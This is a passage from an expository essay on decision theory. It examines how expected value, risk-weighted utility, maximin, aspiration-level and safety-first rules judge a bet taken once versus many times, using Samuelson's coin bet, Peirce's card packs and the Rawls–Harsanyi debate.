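# Expected Value, Maximin and Kelly: How the Right Attitude to Risk Depends on the Number of Independent Bets

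## Bets, portfolios of bets and attitudes to risk

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of the options are uncertain. One of its long-running problems is whether a bet that an agent may reasonably refuse once can become worth taking when the agent can take it many times. The answer depends on the right rule for choosing under risk, which theorists disagree about. Some hold that only a bet's average result matters. Others give extra weight to bad results, or consider only the worst one. The Kelly rule, which is for gamblers and investors who stake their winnings again, concerns the growth of wealth.

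The standard example is a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered some colleagues at lunch and described in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept if Samuelson promised him a hundred such bets. He explained that one toss was too few for the law of averages to work in his favour, but that over a hundred he was "virtually sure to come out ahead".

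The colleague refused the single bet because a loss would hurt too much, and accepted the hundred because an overall loss was very unlikely. Samuelson thought this combination was a mistake. He proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the hundred could lead to, must also refuse the hundred. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson thinks the colleague's position is defensible, and points out that the issue applies to much more than coin tosses. For example, extended warranties on laptops generally cost more than they return on average, so going without one is a favourable bet. Someone who buys the warranty for a single laptop would probably not buy it for a hundred.

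### The terms

The *expected value* of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Samuelson's offer, called the coin bet from here on, has an expected value of ½ × $200 + ½ × (−$100) = $50. An agent who ranks options by expected value alone is *risk-neutral*, and takes the coin bet because $50 is more than the $0 from declining.

A *risk-averse* agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) gives the example of a person who would rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing, although ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 is also $50. Samuelson's colleague went further than this definition requires, because he preferred nothing to a bet worth $50 on average. A mildly risk-averse person might well have taken that bet.

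An agent's *utility* function u assigns each outcome a number, so that she prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. If a bet yields outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … . Suppose her utility is the square root of her wealth and she owns $100. Refusing the coin bet gives her a utility of √100 = 10. Taking it gives an expected utility of ½ × √300 + ½ × √0 ≈ 8.7, so she refuses. With $1,000 she would accept, since ½ × √1,200 + ½ × √900 ≈ 32.3 is higher than √1,000 ≈ 31.6.

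*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcome of the coin bet is −$100 and the worst outcome of refusing is $0, so an agent who follows maximin refuses, whatever the probabilities are.

Finally, bets are *independent* when knowing the result of one does not help you predict the others. The chance of losing two independent coin bets is ½ × ½ = ¼. Gamblers often expect a run of bad luck to correct itself, but independence rules this out. Whelan (2025), in *Repeated Gambles*, describes an evening in 1913 when black came up 26 times in a row at roulette in the Monte Carlo casino. Gamblers bet large sums on red, convinced that the streak had to end, but the odds on each spin had not changed.

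### Two reasons to refuse a good bet

The square-root agent refuses the coin bet because extra money is worth less to her the more she already has. Daniel Bernoulli made this idea famous in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, repeats his example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. Buying the ticket is a good choice for a rich man but not for a pauper, even though the odds and prizes are the same.

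Other people refuse good bets because they dislike the risk itself. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) distinguishes this motive from having no use for a larger prize. It describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second has no value for her. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, but will not give up a guaranteed cup without a very large possible gain. Stefánsson and Bradley take a similar case from the philosopher Bengt Hansson, in which a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves turns down an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk averse, but the gambler replies that he is neutral about risk and simply has no use for more copies.

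The standard theory represents both motives the same way, with a utility function that flattens out as the good increases. Some theorists accept this because they want utility only to represent choices, and the two coffee drinkers choose alike. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that people also use the theory to explain choices and give advice, and that the reason for a choice matters for both. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the motives formally. In her *risk-weighted expected utility*, the utility function records how much the agent values each outcome, and a second function, r, records how much weight she gives to a gain that comes only with probability p. If every dollar counts the same to her and r(p) = p², she values the coin bet at its worst result plus the weighted improvement on it, −100 + (½)² × 300 = −25, and refuses it.

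It is now disputed whether one has to leave expected utility theory to separate the value of money from attitudes to risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that the utility function can be split into two parts. The first, f, is the value of money when no risk is involved, measured by how the agent trades money against a yardstick good. The second, g, is a pure attitude to risk, and the utility of an amount of money m is u(m) = g(f(m)). On their assumptions g must be linear or exponential, a form known as *constant absolute risk aversion* because the agent's willingness to take a given bet does not change with how much value she already has. Two people could then value money identically and still accept different gambles. The argument depends on a yardstick good whose quantity never affects the agent's choices among money gambles. It seems to establish that the two motives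 are distinct in principle, but not how to tell them apart in a given person.

This distinction matters when bets are repeated. An agent who is cautious only because money has diminishing value treats a hundred bets as one large gamble over final wealth, and gives the chance of ending behind no weight beyond the utilities of the outcomes. An agent who dislikes risk as such may care directly about how widely the results vary or how likely a loss is, and both change with the number of bets.

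### What changes as the bets add up

The usual measure of scatter is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the expected value. In the coin bet both results lie $150 away from the expected value of $50, so the standard deviation is $150.

If n independent bets each have expected value μ and standard deviation σ, their total has expected value nμ. Variances of independent quantities add, a lemma that Queen Mary University of London's *Probability & Statistics II* uses to prove the law of large numbers, so the total has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. The worst case is n times the worst single result, so it grows in proportion to n, as the mean does, while the standard deviation grows only as √n. The average result per bet has mean μ and a standard deviation that shrinks to σ/√n.

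Repeating the bet lowers the chance of a loss only because the bets are independent. If one toss settled all hundred of the colleague's bets, he would face an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. The expected total would still be $5,000, but the standard deviation would be $15,000 and the chance of a loss would be 50%, as it is for a single bet.

The *law of large numbers*, which Jacob Bernoulli proved in a book published in 1713, follows from the shrinking spread of the average. For any margin ε above zero, the probability that the average result differs from μ by ε or more falls towards zero as n grows. A standard inequality shows that this probability is at most σ²/(nε²). The colleague loses money over a hundred coin bets only if the average result falls more than $50 below its mean, so the probability of a loss is at most 22,500 ÷ (100 × 2,500), or 9%, and the true figure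 is far lower.

Early bad luck fades from the average even if no later good luck cancels it. Ten losses at the start cost $1,000, which is $100 a bet after ten bets but only $1 a bet after a thousand. The law of large numbers concerns this average, but the $1,000 is still lost, and the wealth of someone who takes a hundred bets at full stakes depends on the total.

### The coin bet and the long shot

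The chances of loss below come from the binomial formula. If each of n independent bets has probability p of winning, the probability of exactly k wins is the number of ways of picking k bets out of n, times pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

| Number of coin bets | Expected total | Standard deviation of total | Standard deviation of average | Chance of overall loss | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | $150 | 50% | −$100 |
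| 2 | $100 | $212 | $106 | 25% | −$200 |
| 10 | $500 | $474 | $47 | 17% | −$1,000 |
| 25 | $1,250 | $750 | $30 | 5% | −$2,500 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $15 | about 1 in 2,300 | −$10,000 |

The colleague needs at least 34 wins out of 100 to come out ahead, and with 33 he loses $100. If he does lose money, there is a more than even chance that he loses only that $100. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Stefánsson quotes, wrote that "no sane person would reject" the hundred bets. A short series is much less attractive, and Samuelson reports that his colleague would not have taken two bets.

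The last column shows the opposite trend. The probability of losing all hundred tosses is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, roughly one in 10³⁰, and most people would ignore it. Samuelson replied by imagining someone already at bare subsistence, for whom any loss would be close to unbearable. Such a person might act as a "minimaxer", his word for someone who keeps the maximum possible loss as small as possible, and would be no more tempted by a thousand tosses than by one.

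The coin bet is unusually favourable because it wins half the time and pays two to one. The second running example, the long shot, has a stake of 1 and pays back 40 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 1, equal to the stake. Whelan (2025), in *The Law of Large Numbers and the Central Limit Theorem*, gives the variance of such a bet as k²(1/p − 1), where k is now the expected payout on a stake of 1 and p is the chance of winning. For the long shot, the variance is 4 × 19 = 76 and the standard deviation is about 8.7.

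| Number of long shots | Expected total gain | Standard deviation of total | Standard deviation of average | Chance of ending behind | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 95% | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 2.8 | 60% | −10 |
| 40 | 40 | 55 | 1.4 | 13% | −40 |
| 100 | 100 | 87 | 0.9 | 12% | −100 |
| 200 | 200 | 123 | 0.6 | 3% | −200 |

Going from 40 bets to 100 hardly reduces the chance of being behind, because that chance depends on how many wins the agent needs to cover her stakes. After 40 bets, a single win pays back exactly the 40 staked, so she is behind only if she has won nothing. She has a 27% chance of being exactly level and a 60% chance of being ahead. After one more bet, a single win no longer covers the stakes, and the chance of being behind jumps to 39%. That chance falls over the long run in a saw-tooth pattern, jumping each time she needs another win.

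The long shot needs more repetition than the coin bet because its spread is much larger relative to its mean. The expected total equals the standard deviation of the total after (σ/μ)² bets, which is 9 for the coin bet and 76 for the long shot. With a smaller edge, the number of bets needed can be very large. Martinez and Zeilberger (2023), in *A Guide to the Risk-Averse Gambler and Resolving the St. Petersburg Paradox*, computed exact chances for a bet with an expected gain of 0.1, which loses 1 nine times in ten and wins 10 otherwise. A gambler who plays it 100 times has only a 55% chance of finishing ahead, rising to 84% after 1,000 plays and 99.9% after 10,000. They also calculated the chance at 100 plays using the usual bell-curve approximation and got 62%, so the approximation can overstate the chance of finishing ahead on a lopsided bet when n is modest.

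More bets can even make a loss of a given size more likely for a while. Whelan considers a gambler who stakes €1 at a time on even-money bets with an expected profit of one cent each. Her chance of being down €20 or more rises to about 19% after 2,000 rounds and then falls, because the spread of her results at first grows faster than her expected total profit. The calculation assumes that she can keep paying her losses until her advantage produces a profit, and that she stakes the same sum each time. If she staked a share of her wealth instead, her results would compound.

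In the third running example, the thin-edge bet, an agent gives up a certain 1 unit of good for a 1% chance of 101 units. The bet's expected value is 1.01 units, but an agent who takes it once has a 99% chance of ending with nothing.

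## Why an expected value should guide a choice made only once

Someone who takes the thin-edge bet once will get either 101 units or nothing, not the expected value of 1.01 units. Expected value usually matters because it roughly predicts the payoff per bet over many bets, but this reason does not obviously apply to someone who will bet only once. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that the single case raised a puzzle about acting on probabilities at all.

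### Peirce's two packs of cards

In "The Doctrine of Chances" (1878), Peirce imagines a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and one black, and the other 25 black and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery, so he will never face the choice again. Peirce thinks it would be folly to deny that he should draw from the mostly red pack, which gives him a 25 in 26 chance of happiness.

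Peirce found this hard to explain because he took a probability to be a proportion in a long series. On this view, an inference is 96% probable if inferences of that kind lead to the truth about 96 times in 100 in the long run, but a single draw is either red or black. If the man chooses the mostly red pack and draws its one black card, he can say that he acted reasonably, but Peirce thinks this would only show that his reason was worthless to him.

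More draws would not remove the problem. A person takes a finite number of risks in a lifetime, and all of them together could still turn out badly, so Peirce thought a lifetime differed from the single draw only in degree. A gambler with favourable odds and a fixed stake may never go broke, so Peirce overstated the case when he added that anyone who gambled forever would eventually be ruined by a losing run, but his point about finite lives does not depend on that claim.

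Peirce concluded that the man can reason logically only if his interests extend beyond his own fate to an unlimited community. If the members of that community follow the odds, they will succeed about as often as the odds indicate. The man need not be so selfless himself. He only has to recognise that someone who cared equally about every such case would choose the mostly red pack, and then imitate that person. Peirce admitted that this requires a hope that the community will never end.

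The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, accepts the puzzle but rejects the solution. He would choose the better pack mainly to avoid a terrible fate himself, and he finds it incredible that altruism could be his reason. He also objects that if following the odds were reasonable only because it brings more success in the long run, people would have less and less reason to do so near the end of their lives, when they have few choices left. Putnam concludes that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which does not derive from the long run or from anyone's welfare. He cannot justify this obligation any further, and quotes Wittgenstein's remark that his "spade is turned".

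Putnam seems right about the man's motive, but he may have given up on an explanation too early. Much of the puzzle comes from Peirce's view that probability has no meaning in a single case, which other philosophers reject. Beebee and Papineau (1997), in *Probability as a Guide to Life*, argue that the right probability to act on is the one relative to what the agent knows. In their example, Alma tosses a coin, covers it with her hand and offers you £2 against your £1 that it is not heads. The coin has already landed, so in one sense the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. But you don't know which, so the probability to act on is still 50%, which gives the bet an expected gain of 50p. In the same way, Peirce's man can attach a probability of 96% to succeeding in his one draw.

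He still needs a reason to prefer 96% to 4%, and he can find one by comparing the packs card by card. He could number the cards in each pack from 1 to 26 so that card 1 is red in both packs, card 26 is black in both, and the other 24 are red in the mostly red pack and black in the other. Whichever number he draws, the mostly red pack gives him a result at least as good as the other pack would, and for 24 of the numbers it saves him from misery. He has to assume that all the numbers are equally likely, and that he may compare the packs as if he would draw the same number from each. These assumptions are much easier to accept than an unlimited community.

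But the two packs offer the same prizes, so the man only has to prefer a larger chance of the better prize. Accepting the thin-edge bet is harder to justify. If drawing one card from a hundred decided the bet, refusing would be better by 1 unit on 99 of the cards, and accepting would be better by 100 units on the remaining one. An agent needs some further reason to let that one card outweigh the other 99.

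### The long-run argument

The traditional reason is that maximising expected value pays in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this argument to the mathematician William Feller. Applied to expected value, it has five steps:

1. The agent will face a long series of independent bets of the same kind.
2. By the law of large numbers, her average result per bet will very probably be close to the expected value of one bet.
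3. So if she always takes the option with the higher expected value, she will very probably end up with more than if she always takes the other.
4. She should follow the policy that will very probably leave her with more.
5. Therefore she should take the option with the higher expected value on each occasion, including this one.

Someone who will take the thin-edge bet only once can stop at the first step, because she does not face a series. The law of large numbers is a *limit theorem*, so it describes what happens as the number of bets grows without end. It does not guarantee that the average will be close to the expected value after any finite number of bets. The inequality behind the law does bound the probability of a large deviation for each number of bets, but the bound can be useless. For a single thin-edge bet, the probability of a result 0.01 units or more from the mean is bounded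 only by about 1,000,000, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

Even a fairly long series gives little support to the thin-edge bet. After 100 bets, the agent has a 63% chance of having more than someone who took the certain unit every time, since a single win puts her ahead. After 1,000 bets she needs ten wins, and her chance of being ahead is only 54%. Her chance reaches 84% only after about a million bets.

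Some uncertainty remains however long the series is. Samuelson contrasts a lottery owner who has sold every ticket, and so faces no risk, with casino managers, who have the odds in their favour but can never be sure that a run of luck will not break the bank. "Epsilon ain't zero," he writes, meaning that the chance of failure can be very small without being zero.

This causes a deeper problem at the fourth step. An agent lives through only one long series, so she chooses a policy for it only once. The law of large numbers shows that maximising expected value will probably do better over that series. But if she needs a reason to act on probabilities in a single case, she needs one here too, and the argument cannot supply that reason without assuming it. The argument still gives someone who already acts on very high probabilities a reason to maximise expected value over a very long series.

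Few important choices form such a series anyway. The Stanford entry points out that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and with different prospects each time. The results also aren't always independent. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria may have spread. A lifetime of varied choices might serve as a series for small bets, as Thoma argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, but that argument doesn't cover a large bet that comes only once.

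### An argument without repetition

Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, describe expected utility theory as resting on a long-run view of single events, and cite the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's best-known argument, from 1944, does not need any repetition. It concerns an agent who compares *lotteries*, each of which yields certain outcomes with certain probabilities, and it assumes that her preferences satisfy four axioms:

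- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then for some probability p she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a p chance of A to a p chance of B when both come with the same alternative C, for any p above zero.

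Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent has a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. By continuity, she finds any outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, she can replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to one overall chance of the best outcome. This chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery makes it larger.

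For Peirce's man, happiness has a utility of 1 and misery a utility of 0, so the mostly red pack has an expected utility of 25/26 and the other pack 1/26. He can therefore justify his choice without appealing to a long run or a community, provided he accepts the axioms.

The result does not establish risk neutrality, because two agents can satisfy all four axioms and still disagree about the thin-edge bet. Let 101 units have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. One agent might find a certain unit exactly as good as a 1 in 101 chance (about 0.99%) of 101 units. Her utility is proportional to the number of units, and she takes the bet because it offers a 1% chance, which is slightly more. Another agent might find the certain unit as good as a 5% chance of 101 units, so she refuses. Both can satisfy the axioms even if each unit is a life saved and every life counts equally. Showing that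 the second agent is wrong would require a further premise, that utility must be proportional to the amount of good.

The axioms are open to dispute. Putnam describes someone torn between a religious life and a life of pleasure. She prefers a life of pleasure with a responsive lover to one with an unresponsive lover, but has no preference between either of these and the religious life. If lacking a preference means being indifferent, she violates the axioms. A decision theorist might warn that she wouldn't object if someone swapped the better life of pleasure for the religious life, and then the religious life for the worse life of pleasure. Putnam replies that she would object, because she wants to make this choice herself. The forum post *Expected utility without the independence axiom* calls independence the most controversial of the four axioms, and Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives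 it up.

### Aiming to come out ahead

The psychologist Lola Lopes objected to judging short-run choices by long-run standards. Wedell and Bockenholt describe a simulation she published in 1981, in which imaginary businesses sold the St. Petersburg bet for $100. In Samuelson's version, the seller tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $1 for a head on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible payment adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. A risk-neutral seller should therefore refuse to sell the bet at any price. Yet after a million sales each, 90 of Lopes's 100 businesses were still in profit.

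An infinite expected value was evidently a poor guide for these sellers, even over a million sales. But a real business cannot pay out an unlimited sum. If the seller can pay at most $1,048,576, the expected payment falls to $11, and a risk-neutral seller would gladly accept $100 to offer the game. So the simulation is weak evidence against maximising expected value when the stakes are finite.

Lopes has a better case when the agent has an *aspiration level*, a result the agent particularly wants to reach. In *When time is of the essence*, Lopes (1996) defends rules based on the probability of reaching it. If Samuelson's colleague mainly wanted to avoid losing money, a hundred coin bets would suit him far better than one. In a passage Stefánsson quotes, Lopes calls his pair of answers "eminently sensible" and criticises expected utility theory for making them irrational. The psychologists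 Tversky and Bar-Hillel (1983) criticised her earlier article in *Risk*. They suggested that people judge results as gains and losses from a reference point, and that preferences can reverse when this point moves. That could explain the colleague's answers without justifying them.

Samuelson examined a simple version of the idea, in which an agent chooses whichever of two options is more likely to leave her better off. Such an agent is indifferent about a single coin bet and accepts a hundred. She must also accept two, since they give her a 75% chance of finishing ahead, but the colleague refused two.

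She also has to ignore how much she might win or lose. Samuelson's example is a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept even if they could afford to lose. She would accept it because she has a 51% chance of gaining. A risk-neutral agent would also accept it, because its expected value is $20,000. If the possible loss is ten million instead, the expected value is −$4.39 million and the risk-neutral agent refuses, but she still accepts because her chance of gaining hasn't changed.

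The rule can even give her circular preferences. Samuelson described three options that do this, and the amounts below fit his description. Separate draws determine the outcomes of X and Z.

| Option | 51% chance | 49% chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | win $10 | lose $1,000 | −$484.90 |
| Y | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Z | lose $10 | win $1,000 | $484.90 |

She prefers X to Y because X has a 51% chance of giving her more than nothing. She prefers Y to Z because Z has a 51% chance of costing her money. But she also prefers Z to X, because X turns out better only if she would win $10 on X and lose $10 on Z, which has a probability of 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. These preferences violate transitivity and make her easy to exploit. If she holds Y, she will pay a dollar to exchange it for X, another to exchange X for Z, and a third to exchange Z for Y, which leaves her holding Y again and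 $3 poorer.

An agent with a fixed target avoids the circle. If she wants only to finish with a gain, her chances are 51% with X, 49% with Z and zero with Y, so she ranks the options in that order. In effect she maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for any gain and 0 for anything else. This can make sense for someone who needs a particular sum tonight to pay the rent. For most people it is a strange way to value money, because it means risking $1,000 on X to win $10 when Z offers nearly the same chance of winning $1,000.

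Wedell and Bockenholt describe a more plausible version with two stages. The agent first discards any option whose chance of reaching her target is too low, then chooses among the rest by another standard, such as expected value. She now pays some attention to the amounts, but she can violate independence. Suppose she insists on at least an even chance of a gain, and must choose between $10 for certain and a 60% chance of $100. Both options pass, and she takes the chance of $100 because its expected value is $60. Now suppose each option also has a 20% chance of being cancelled, which would leave her with nothing. Her chance of the $100 falls to 48%, so she discards that option and takes an 80% chance of $10, giving up $40 of expected value.

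## Maximin and the number of bets

An agent who wants a good chance of coming out ahead becomes more willing to take the coin bet as the number of tosses grows, but an agent who follows maximin, Samuelson's "minimaxer", refuses however many tosses she is offered. The worst total from n coin bets is a loss of $100n, and she loses nothing by refusing. The chance of losing all of a hundred tosses is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but this makes no difference to her choice because her rule doesn't depend on probabilities.

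She would still refuse if a winning toss paid $2 million, or if her chance of winning each toss were 999 in 1,000. She also ranks a hundred independent bets equally with a hundred bets settled by a single toss, because the worst case in both is a loss of $10,000. In Buchak's risk-weighted theory, maximin is the extreme case in which any improvement on the worst result gets no weight unless it is certain.

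Maximin does not always suit an agent who has only one chance, even though she cannot rely on an average. In Peirce's example of the two packs of cards, the man could draw a black card from either, so the worst outcome is eternal misery whichever he chooses. Maximin therefore gives him no reason to prefer the pack with 25 red cards.

### The case for maximin

Maximin and its variants were nevertheless the prevailing view of choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, as Harsanyi (1975) recalls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Abraham Wald developed the version that statisticians use. A statistician often knows how noisy her measurements are, but not the true value of what she is measuring. Under Wald's rule, she averages over the noise and assumes the worst only about the true value. She calculates each method's expected loss for every possible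 true value, and chooses the method whose largest expected loss is smallest.

If she knows that the coin is fair, Wald's rule therefore lets her accept the coin bet, because its expected value is $50. If she knows only that her chance of winning, q, is between 30% and 60%, she refuses the bet, because its expected value is 300q − 100 dollars, which is −$10 at the bottom of that range. She also refuses a hundred such bets, because their worst expected total is −$1,000.

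The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin. He asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. In this *original position*, he argued, they would choose roughly as if an enemy were going to assign them their places. But Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, also writes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide". He thinks it becomes plausible when three conditions hold together, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

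- The agent cannot know the probabilities, or her estimates of them are very insecure.
- She cares very little about anything she could gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls illustrates the rule with a choice among three decisions, whose results depend on circumstances the agent cannot control:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
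|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Second | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Third | $500 | $600 | $800 |

Maximin favours the third decision, which guarantees $500. A risk-neutral agent who thought circumstances 2 and 3 equally likely would choose it too if she gave circumstance 1 a probability of at least about 21%. So an agent with no idea of the probability of circumstance 1 already has some reason for caution. If $500 covers everything she needs and a loss of $700 would leave her homeless, the third decision looks clearly right.

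### Letting negligible chances decide

Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but it requires flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a bad job, so an agent who follows maximin must stay in New York, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the better job. Harsanyi adds that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

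He calls this a failure of continuity, the third of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose death has a utility of 0, the excellent job 1 and the poor job 0.99, so the agent thinks the poor job is nearly as good as the excellent one. Her expected utility from flying is 1 minus the probability of a crash, so she should fly if that probability is below 1%. Under maximin there is no such threshold, and she should refuse to fly whether the probability is one in a billion or one in two.

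The example depends on Harsanyi's explicit assumption that she has no chance of dying soon if she stays in New York. In reality she might die there too, so death would be the worst outcome of both jobs and maximin would give her no reason to prefer either. The same goes for crossing the street, since people also have fatal accidents at home. So in everyday life maximin may leave an agent without guidance more often than it confines her to her house, though that is hardly a better result for the rule.

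Rawls discusses a similar difficulty. Suppose one option pays either 0 or k, and another pays either 1/k or 1, where k can be any whole number. An agent who follows maximin always takes the second option. When k is 1,000, she gives up a possible 1,000 units to guarantee at least a thousandth of a unit. Rawls agrees that this is irrational for some large enough k. He replies that such extreme choices do not arise in the design of a real society, where other principles of justice and the facts of economics limit the options. This protects his use of maximin, but an agent facing an ordinary gamble may face such choices.

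Rawls never recommended maximin for flights and job offers, so these examples do not refute him. He and Harsanyi disagree about whether maximin is ever reasonable when maximising expected utility would lead to a very different choice. Harsanyi says it never is, and he seems to be right as far as two of Rawls's conditions go. These are that the agent cares little about gains above a secure minimum and that she could hardly bear to fall below it. If both hold, her utility function is steep below that minimum and almost flat above it. The agent with the job offers has a utility function like this, and she still turns down any flight with more than a 1% chance of crashing even though she maximises expected utility.

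The condition that probabilities are unknown is harder for Harsanyi to accommodate. An expected-utility maximiser must assign probabilities even when they are little more than guesses, and Rawls thinks it unreasonable to base a fundamental decision on such guesses when she must justify that decision to others. The strongest argument for maximin therefore depends mainly on how little the agent knows.

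### One chance or many

Having only one chance does not by itself satisfy any of Rawls's conditions. Someone offered a single coin bet knows the odds exactly, can probably recover from losing $100, and has a use for another $200. She would need a reason other than Rawls's conditions to refuse the bet.

Someone who makes a single bet may still meet the conditions more easily than someone who makes many. If she has never faced this kind of choice, and knows of nobody who has, she has no record to estimate the odds from. She may also be staking most of what she has. Someone who makes a hundred bets, each with a small part of her wealth, can make up a loss on any one of them from the others, unless a single loss can end the whole series. That danger is greatest when she stakes her winnings again. The number of bets matters less to the condition about gains above the minimum, because a person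 who has no use for more money has no use for winnings, however many bets she makes.

Making many bets can also let an agent estimate the probabilities she lacks, but this helps only if she sees the results in time to act on them. If her chance of winning each coin bet is 50%, the share she wins in a hundred tosses will usually be within 5 percentage points of that. She could then be fairly confident that the true chance is not 30%, and go on betting. Samuelson deliberately removed this advantage from his offer. He specifies in a footnote that the colleague must commit to all hundred tosses and will hear only the overall result, so he cannot use the early tosses to decide whether to continue.

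### Ignoring the least likely losses

An agent who knows the odds can be cautious without basing the decision on the worst case alone. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a *safety-first* rule for investors. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes an investor who sets a level of wealth that would count as a disaster. Among the portfolios whose expected final wealth is at least that level, the investor chooses the one with the smallest probability of disaster.

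*Value at risk*, a measure that banks use, starts from a probability instead. An investor's 5% value at risk is the smallest amount for which she has at most a 5% chance of losing more. The last two columns of the table apply the same idea to the coin bet, giving the highest totals that the agent has at most a 5% and a 1% chance of falling below.

| Number of coin bets | Worst total | 5% level | 1% level |
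|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 4 | −$400 | −$400 | −$400 |
| 10 | −$1,000 | −$400 | −$700 |
| 25 | −$2,500 | −$100 | −$400 |
| 50 | −$5,000 | +$700 | +$100 |
| 100 | −$10,000 | +$2,600 | +$1,400 |

With four bets or fewer, the chance of losing every toss is above 5%, so an agent who looks at the 5% level judges the bets exactly as she would under maximin. The two rules differ only when there are enough bets to bring the chance of the worst case below 5%. For the long shot this takes 59 bets, because 58 bets still leave a 5.1% chance of winning nothing.

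Suppose an agent accepts a series of coin bets only if her chance of an overall loss is below 5%. Like the colleague, she refuses one bet, where the chance is 50%, and two, where it is 25%, but accepts a hundred. An agent who chose whichever option was more likely to leave her better off would have to accept two bets.

Her chance of a loss first falls below 5% at 18 bets, where it is 4.8%. At 19 bets it is back above 8%, because six wins leave her level after 18 tosses but $100 down after 19. It stays below 5% from 26 bets onwards. If her limit is 1% instead, the chance first falls below it at 42 bets and stays below it from 50. Under the 5% limit she oddly accepts 18 favourable bets but refuses 19, only because she gives a loss of $100 the same importance as a loss of $1,000.

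Roy's rule can work even for an investor who does not know the full odds. *A Comment on "Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion"* points out that his result does not assume any particular distribution of returns. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of disaster using only the mean and the standard deviation. For n coin bets, it implies that the chance of a loss is at most 9/n. An agent who knew only the bets' mean and standard deviation would need 180 of them to be sure that this chance was at most 5%, and 900 to be sure that it was at most 1%.

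How many bets are safe also depends on what counts as a disaster. If the agent can bear any loss smaller than $1,000, then nine coin bets are safe, because she can lose at most $900. With more bets, her chance of losing $1,000 or more rises to 0.22% at 19, then falls to about 1 in 25,000 at a hundred. If she cared only about avoiding disaster, she would take nine bets or fewer and give up the much larger expected gain from a hundred.

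A more serious weakness of a fixed probability limit is that it ignores how large the losses could be. Suppose a bet has a 97% chance of winning $10 and a 3% chance of losing $10,000. Its expected value is −$290.30, which makes it a terrible bet for almost anyone. But an agent accepts it if she checks only that her chance of a loss is below 5%. If someone offers her two such bets, her chance of losing money rises to 5.9% and she refuses. Unlike the colleague, she accepts a single bet, which is her mistake, and refuses more.

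### Learning the odds from many cases

The statistician Herbert Robbins showed in 1951 how a large number of cases can make up for not knowing the odds. In his *compound decision problem*, someone makes many separate decisions of the same form and wants to keep the average error low. Each case has an unknown value of either +1 or −1. The decision-maker sees that value plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has to guess the value.

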